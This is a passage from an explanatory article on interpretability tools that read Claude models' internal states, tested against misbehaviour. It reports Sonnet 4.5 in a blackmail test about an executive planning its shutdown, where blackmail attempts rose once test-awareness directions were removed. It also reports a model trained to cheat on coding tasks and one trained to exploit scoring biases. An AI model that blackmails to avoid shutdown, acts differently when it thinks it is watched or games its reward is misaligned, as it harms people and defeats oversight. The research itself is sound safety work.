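In the strongest test, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate idea without using the lens, by comparing the model's average states on prompts that implied different ideas. They then split each direction into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The lens's part usually accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the lens's part fixed. So although the lens can express only a small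 part of a state, that part has most of the influence on the answers to these questions.

### What the model loses when the words are blocked

The researchers tested what else depends on these directions by removing the ten strongest at every token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that the removal would not directly block its answer.

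Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding facts in a passage. But under the strongest version of the block, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and it became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating and writing sonnets.

Performance on math problems declined much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, probably because it could store intermediate results in the text instead of in its states. This supports reading the chain of thought on long problems, because the model seems to depend on what it has written. But the tests with hints show that the model does not always write down everything that affects its answer.

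The researchers compare the directions to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory. In that theory, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, while the rest of its work goes on automatically. The researchers found that about 25 of the lens's directions were active at a time in the middle layers, and that these accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the states. The comparison is about what the directions do, and the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

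Much of the model's behavior does not depend on the words the lens finds in its internal states. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in those states. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's list in all three tasks, so a word's presence there does not show that the model is using it.

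The list can also omit something the model is keeping track of, so an inspector can't rule something out just because it isn't there. When the model continues a text with lines of equal width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written. It breaks the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appear in the list. If someone asks for the count, numbers do appear, and changing them changes the answer.

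### Reading intentions from a list of words

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the lens as a way to catch misbehavior a model does not mention. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens's list contains "fake" and "fictional" early on, then "leverage" as the model reads about the affair.

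The researchers removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction. Before the removal, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Afterward, it wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. This shows that information about testing can affect behavior, which the autoencoder's awareness figures did not show. The model still refused in 93% of runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong regardless of its situation. Removing the directions for "fake" and similar words may also have made the model worse at spotting deception in general, which could have influenced some of its decisions.

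Researchers also applied the lens to a model deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. When the model began to answer an ordinary request for code, the list contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while the list for an unaltered version contained almost none of these words. But the same words had already appeared before the model was trained to cheat, when it had only learned from documents describing how such cheating works. The list can therefore help find models that deserve a closer look, but it can't distinguish an intention to cheat from a strong association with cheating.

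Individual words also need context to be interpreted. In a case from the Opus 4.6 audit much like the one with 491 and 492, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. The lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything. The researchers think the word reflected the system prompt, which had told the model that users could not see its tool calls, although without that context it looks like a plan to deceive.

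They also tried to change these words through training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on suitable reflections. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the lens's list. Removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement, so the directions contributed to the better behavior. But training can also change what the lens finds, so a developer who trains a model to talk about honesty should expect to see "honest" in the list more often.

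### When simpler methods are enough

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains Google DeepMind's move away from fully reverse-engineering networks and recommends trying simple methods first, including reading the chain of thought. The new tools have a mixed record by this standard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks they used to evaluate their descriptions. They designed these tasks to compare autoencoders, so the results do not show that anyone needs an autoencoder to solve them.

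In a more practical test, called an auditing game, an AI agent had to find out why an altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Documents about a made-up Oxford study had taught the model that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, and further training had taught it to exploit them. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found this cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

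This is a real advantage, although the agents still failed more than four times out of five. An autoencoder trained on a layer near the middle of the model revealed the link to the scoring systems, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through showed only individual biases. When agents could search the collection of texts that contained the false study, a simple search worked well and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

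The autoencoder also takes a lot of computation to run and train. It generates hundreds of tokens about every token it examines, so it is impractical for whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training one for the largest Gemma 3 model took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

Almost all of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, whose weights are private, but Anthropic has released code for both tools, and people can try them on open models through Neuronpedia. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a method close to the natural language autoencoder at about the same time.

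Anthropic says the outputs of sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret, and it built the natural language autoencoder to produce text that anyone can read. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the autoencoder's descriptions cover what a state contains at one point, not how the model combines its states or what algorithm it runs. They still had to trace the circuit to find out how Opus 4.6 had arrived at 491 despite the tool's answer.
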